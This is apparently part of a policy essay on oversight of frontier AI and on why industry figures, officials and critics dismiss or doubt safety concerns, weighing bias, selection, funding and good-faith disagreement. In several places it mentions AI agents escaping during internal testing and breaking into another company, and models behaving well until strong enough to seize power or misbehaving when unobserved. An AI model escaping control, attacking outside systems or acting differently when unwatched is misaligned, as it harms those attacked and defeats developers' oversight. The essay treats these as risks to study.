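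An agency's other duties can also compromise its oversight. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate commission. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth, so some members of Congress have discussed moving it. Moving CAISI would help only if it also had a budget that companies can't threaten, staff who don't depend on a developer for their next job, and the right to publish its findings even when they embarrass a company or the White House.

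## Why firms and advocates dismiss central safety concerns

An oversight agency with money and experts can still achieve little if the people it reports to think the danger is imaginary. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Two days later, President Trump replied with six social media posts, calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026).

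Three concerns are central to the debate about frontier AI. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can't stop or correct them. The second is catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to do harm on a huge scale, for instance by making a biological weapon. The third is that companies will build new systems faster than anyone learns to test and supervise them. Someone can accept one of these concerns and reject another. For example, Trump promised that robots would not march into American cities, which doesn't address the concern that a terrorist could use a chatbot to do harm.

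### Five kinds of dismissal

Some critics think the danger isn't real. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a government that ignores aviation experts and pays bloggers to worry about "superintelligent dogs sprouting thumbs" and flying drones into people. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" was a marketing device from the start and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. That may be a good reason to distrust sweeping claims about "AI", but the choice of term doesn't change the fact that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

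Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in copyright suits over AI, only partly dismisses concerns about losing control of AI. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) calls science-fiction scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear", but he considers it plausible that AI will hack its way out of a container and thinks failed alignment is much likelier to cause a catastrophe than malignant AI is.

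Others think the danger is real but far off. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2015 that he didn't worry about evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Such claims have become harder to make as AI has improved, and newer ones tend to include a date. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CBS there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, a claim that doesn't rule out a catastrophe in 2035.

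People who expect developers to fix safety problems as they go often accept that safety matters. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that "human willpower is capable of figuring out how to safely scale these models", partly through open models. Huang calls safety an engineering problem. In 龙 (2026), *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠*, he argues that a company can let AI improve itself internally, because the company must still test the result before release. But harm can occur before release, as when OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing and attacked a company that Nvidia has since bought.

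Others say that rivals make caution pointless. Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, summarises his estimate that safety rules would add at most 1% to 2% to training costs, while the United States has about ten times China's computing power. On those figures, the rules would reduce a tenfold advantage to no less than about 9.8-fold. Delay could matter much more than cost, since a six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. But the argument about rivals restates the race problem without showing that the danger is small, and it supports an agreement among rivals at least as well as it supports hurrying.

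Finally, some dismiss the warnings as self-serving. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested September's alarm was a coordinated "psyop". Huang told CBS that people who predict the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". The investor Kyle Harrison makes the regulatory capture argument that large companies use safety talk to protect themselves from competition (Harrison, 2025, *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*).

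These accusations don't fit together well. Harrison thinks the companies want rules because rules would help them. Trump asked why they would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Huang believes the companies really want relief from existing laws rather than more laws. At most one of these can be any one company's main motive.

### Self-serving bias

Dismissals can be sincere and still follow the speaker's interests. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, 1997) summarises the classic experiments. Pairs of participants negotiated over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One took the motorcyclist's side and the other the driver's, and both read the same evidence from a real case. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess.

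When participants knew their roles before they read the evidence, the riders' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the drivers' on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. The roles had apparently changed how people read the evidence, even though an accurate guess paid better than one that favored their own side. Telling people about the bias beforehand did not help, but in an experiment that asked them to list the weaknesses of their own case, the share of failed negotiations fell from 35% to 4%.

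AI executives have billions of dollars at stake, while the participants had a few dollars, and the evidence about AI risk is at least as ambiguous as the evidence about the accident. Even a modest bias could cause substantial firm error. In the first section's example, a firm that believed its starting risk was 5% when it was 10% would spend $1.6 billion on safety instead of $2.3 billion, and its remaining risk would double from 1% to 2%.

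But the experiments assigned roles at random, which is not how people become chief executives. They also don't show which side is wrong about AI, because that dispute hasn't been settled. Safety researchers whose salaries depend on AI being considered dangerous may also be biased by their role.

The simplest version of this explanation also fits the leading developers badly, since Amodei and Altman have warned about the danger their companies create. Bias may instead affect what they believe about themselves. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) argues that each leader has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his company developing advanced AI first. A leader can believe this and still think the overall risk is very high.

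### The most optimistic founder builds

An industry can underestimate danger even if nobody in it is biased. Suppose building a certain AI system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and many capable founders study the same evidence. Their estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true 10%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Anyone who puts the risk below 5% starts a company.

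| Capable founders | Lowest estimate, on average | Chance that at least one founder goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6.5% | 22% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 62% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 99% |

With 100 founders, at least one almost certainly builds the system, even though the average founder correctly thinks it is too dangerous. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Better evidence weakens this effect. If shared test results cut the standard deviation of the founders' estimates to one percentage point, the lowest of 100 estimates would average 7.5% and hardly anyone would go ahead. Disclosing test results can therefore reduce risk even if no customer reads them.

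Real founders don't match the table exactly. Altman wrote his email about the threat from superhuman AI in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Selection may work on a different belief, such as a founder's confidence that his company would be safer than its competitors. If potential founders vary in that confidence, the people who start companies will tend to be those who overestimate how safe their own would be.

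Selection continues as worried employees leave. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees are very worried, and each year a quarter of them quit, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Even if nobody changes their mind, over three years without new hires the worried share falls from 20% to under 13%.

### Funded doubt

Companies can also pay to create doubt about whether their products are harmful. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews of whether passive smoking is harmful. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not, compared with 10 of the other 75. The difference remained after Barnes and Bero accounted for the reviews' quality, topic and publication date.

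The closest study of AI is *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Johnston used AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets and sort them into nine lines of attack on AI safety, such as that it is a "doomer cult". All nine surged right after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning on 8 September. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-funded political groups.

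This is good evidence that people with a financial interest amplified the attacks, but much weaker evidence than Barnes and Bero's that money changed anyone's conclusions. Barnes and Bero started with reviews on both sides and could compare authors with and without industry ties. Johnston started with accounts that were already attacking safety advocates, so we can't tell how often similar people without industry ties reach the same view. Some of the heaviest posters had no known links to the industry, and a few on the left dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

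The tobacco comparison also fails because AI companies fund both sides of the debate, so money could distort warnings as well as reassurances. Anthropic funded political groups that favour regulation, while OpenAI's allies funded groups that oppose it. Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI, and Mills reports distrust of independent safety evaluators because they share funders with the industry.

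### What employees describe

Accounts from inside the companies suggest that people there feel more unease than contempt about safety concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now runs the AI Futures Project, has since given talks to employees of AI companies. He told Mills that people at these companies go through a "continuous process of conflicted feelings", asking whether they should stop and whether they are the good guys.

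Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, proposed a coalition of AI developers to avoid an arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander (2026) quotes the exchange in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. On this account, Brockman judged the proposal by whether it would help OpenAI beat competitors, without disputing the danger.

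People in a culture like this can neglect a concern that none of them denies. A company may willingly fund a safety team that uses 5% of its chips, and most of its staff may feel responsible for safety, while a review that delays a launch meets fierce resistance because it takes up everyone's time. Whenever caution would require a sacrifice, somebody can find a respectable reason to go ahead, such as the need to stay at the frontier to influence it. OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team and Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause fit this description, but Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models does not.

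These accounts come mostly from people who left, often after losing an argument. Hedley was also recalling meetings from several years earlier. The accounts help show how a concern gets lost inside a company, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

### Disagreement in good faith

Many people have thought carefully about the central concerns and reached a less alarming conclusion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming a separate species that people had to control. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) develops this position and announces a new research organisation, STABL.

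Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions on AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles that keep a capable system from changing the world. Many AI executives take the potential seriously and ignore the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same, which is why they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from AI. STABL aims to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients will still wait years for new drugs unless someone also finds a faster way to run clinical trials.

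They also take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, but they doubt the usual evidence for it. AI has improved quickly on tasks where a computer or a person can easily check the answer, but they see a "growing chasm" on long, open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast doesn't settle this, because it concerned well-specified tasks. A good test would be whether later agents pass the same kind of review.

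Their main proposal is resilience, meaning a society that can withstand misuse and accidents whichever model causes them. If ten developers each account for a tenth of the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, making one developer's model perfectly safe removes a tenth of that risk, whereas disease surveillance that halves the harm from any epidemic halves the expected damage. No developer can charge for that benefit, so on this view most of society's underinvestment in safety is outside the AI companies. Resilience is less convincing as a defense against a system that escapes while its developer is still testing it, since the obstacles that slow the spread of a technology would do little to slow an escape.

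#### Will the market solve alignment?

A more optimistic view is that commercial pressure will solve alignment, because a model that doesn't follow instructions is a bad product. Experience with chatbots partly supports this view. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* criticizes alignment research for becoming, in practice, the work of "building a product that people will pay for". An optimist could accept that description and still welcome the change.

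Commercial pressure acts only on failures that somebody notices. Suppose a model has 100 ways of misbehaving, of which customers can see 80. If the developer fixes 90% of the visible ones, only 28 failures remain in total, but the share that customers can't see has risen from 20% to 71%. Whether these hidden failures are dangerous depends on how capable the model is and whether it misbehaves more when nobody is watching. Commercial pressure also does little to prevent misuse, because a model that follows instructions well is useful to malicious customers too.

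*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, objects that the safety community has no standard argument to answer. They have a point about testability. If someone predicts that AI will behave well until it is strong enough to seize power, good behaviour today can't count against the prediction. But it can't confirm that AI is safe either, because both theories predict it. Testing whether models behave differently when they believe nobody is observing them would provide evidence that distinguishes the two.

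In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. This could explain much of the mutual contempt, even if neither side is acting in bad faith.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some people suspect instead that those who raise the alarm are exaggerating. Alexander distinguishes three versions of this suspicion, in which companies exaggerate AI's dangers to make it sound powerful, to distract from present harms such as plagiarism, or to obtain rules that shut out competitors. He calls all three clearly false, because independent experts are just as worried, company leaders said the same things before they had companies, and such plots would be very stupid.

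His main statistical evidence is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

Worried researchers may be more likely to answer such a survey. If 35% of all researchers held the more pessimistic view and were twice as likely to respond, they would make up 52% of the answers. Even then, about a third of the field would see a serious danger, far too many for a corporate plot to explain. But the survey figures Alexander gives don't compare academics with company staff, so they are better evidence that academics are worried than that academics are as worried as company staff.

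Being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, recently put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10% to 20%. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he has also called estimates like his a "wild guess".

Alexander's evidence about individuals is stronger. Amodei was already debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, and Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, although Alexander overstates his independence by saying he had no affiliation with a major AI company.

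#### The best replies

A month before Alexander wrote, Karpf conceded that the warnings are sincere, but argued that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them". He described the AI safety community as a closed group whose members had talked each other into extreme conclusions, and saw marketing as a by-product of their alarm. He also predicted that Coxon would soon have another well-paid job in AI safety. Karpf's view explains the 2013 debate as well as Alexander's does, but it explains the survey less well because most academics who publish at AI conferences do not belong to that community.

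The claim that warnings work as advertising is also hard to reconcile with September's fall in stocks, which RTL Today attributes to the growing alarm. Anthropic still managed a record share sale two months later, so the warnings didn't ruin its business, but telling investors about human extinction seems unlikely to have been the best way to attract them.

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested the distraction theory directly by showing people headlines about AI catastrophes. The headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Greenwood's complaint is mainly about who gets money and official attention, which the experiments did not measure. Still, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI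 over harm to users despite the autumn's talk of extinction.

Alexander's argument is weakest against critics whose objections don't depend on motives. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Honest people can make such decisions. A sincere company can also prefer the version of a safety law that suits it, as Anthropic's leaked draft bill may illustrate. Harrison observed in 2025 that companies' positions on open models matched what they sold. This suggests that commercial interests influence which remedies companies support, even if the companies did not invent the danger.

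On the left, suspicion of AI companies seems to have extended to the technology itself. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) quotes the magazine n+1, which called the word "intelligence" the industry's greatest feat of marketing. Campaigners who have watched technology companies exaggerate for years have good reason to doubt their claims, but those doubts are no reason to think the technology is weak.

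### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

A speaker's motive makes a statement less informative, but not false. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. An expert with no stake in the matter would issue a warning 80% of the time if the system were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't. That expert's warning should raise your estimate to 50%. A company that gains from alarm might issue a warning 90% of the time if the system were dangerous and 80% of the time if it weren't. Its warning should raise your estimate only to 22%.

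A warning from someone who profits from it is almost no evidence either way, so you have to look at other evidence. If you put the risk at 20% before hearing the warning, it gives you no reason to go lower. It is a mistake to conclude that AI must be safe because Anthropic profits from fear, or that it must be dangerous because Huang sells chips. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. Their financial stakes are a reason to give less weight to both LeCun's reassurance and Amodei's warnings.

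Huang accepts that concerns about AI safety are legitimate, and says that the industry should go "not faster than we should". This concession is more informative than his 0% figure because it goes against his interest as head of the company that supplies most of the industry's chips.

Debate about motives also tends to replace debate about AI. When Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate, Pinker replied that he had offered reasonable arguments for thinking AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026) answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker's public writing about AI had been dishonourable. Even if that complaint were fair, Pinker's arguments could still be right.

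### Telling bias from disagreement

Past forecasts are the most obvious test. According to 龙, Huang told a September conference that AI alarmists had wrongly predicted the end of radiology, and that people had once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. He also cited a forecast that AI would write 90% of code within a year, which now looks premature rather than foolish, since AI writes most of the leading developers' code. Some of these predictions were plainly wrong, but a critic can make anyone's record look terrible by choosing which predictions to count. A fair comparison would include every dated forecast from both sides, with probabilities.

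For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI spend weeks discussing it with sceptical forecasters. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the typical sceptic at about 0.1%. Neither group could name many events before 2030 that would bring their estimates much closer. But both saw a substantial chance that AI would lead to something terrible over the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, and further evidence will settle it only slowly.

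Following people through changes of employer would test bias more directly. Researchers could ask several hundred AI scientists for their risk estimates every year and compare those who join a frontier developer with those who don't. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Before joining | After joining | After leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-serving bias | as worried as other scientists | less worried | more worried again |
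| Selection | already less worried | no change | no change |
| Disagreement unrelated to employment | as worried as other scientists | no change | no change |

New employees also see private evidence, which could honestly change their minds. The survey could allow for this by asking them to estimate the risk from both their own company's models and rivals' models. Better knowledge of the technology should move both estimates in roughly the same direction, whereas loyalty should mostly lower the estimate for their employer. Existing cases can't replace such a survey. Amodei's concern has lasted through several jobs, but Coxon and Kokotajlo left because they were already worried, so their views after leaving don't show that leaving changed them.

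An experiment could copy Babcock and Loewenstein's design by having staff at several developers read the same account of an AI agent escaping from a test, with the company's name changed at random. If OpenAI's employees rated the escape as less serious when it happened at OpenAI than at Google, and Google's employees did the reverse, the difference would measure self-serving bias. If the company's name didn't affect the ratings, bias would be a poor explanation for the employees' disagreements.

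To test whether funding influences doubts about AI risk, researchers could repeat Barnes and Bero's study using reviews of AI risk. Judges who didn't know the authors' names would rate each review's quality, and other researchers would record who funded it. They would need to count grants from philanthropists who fear AI as well as money from companies that sell it.
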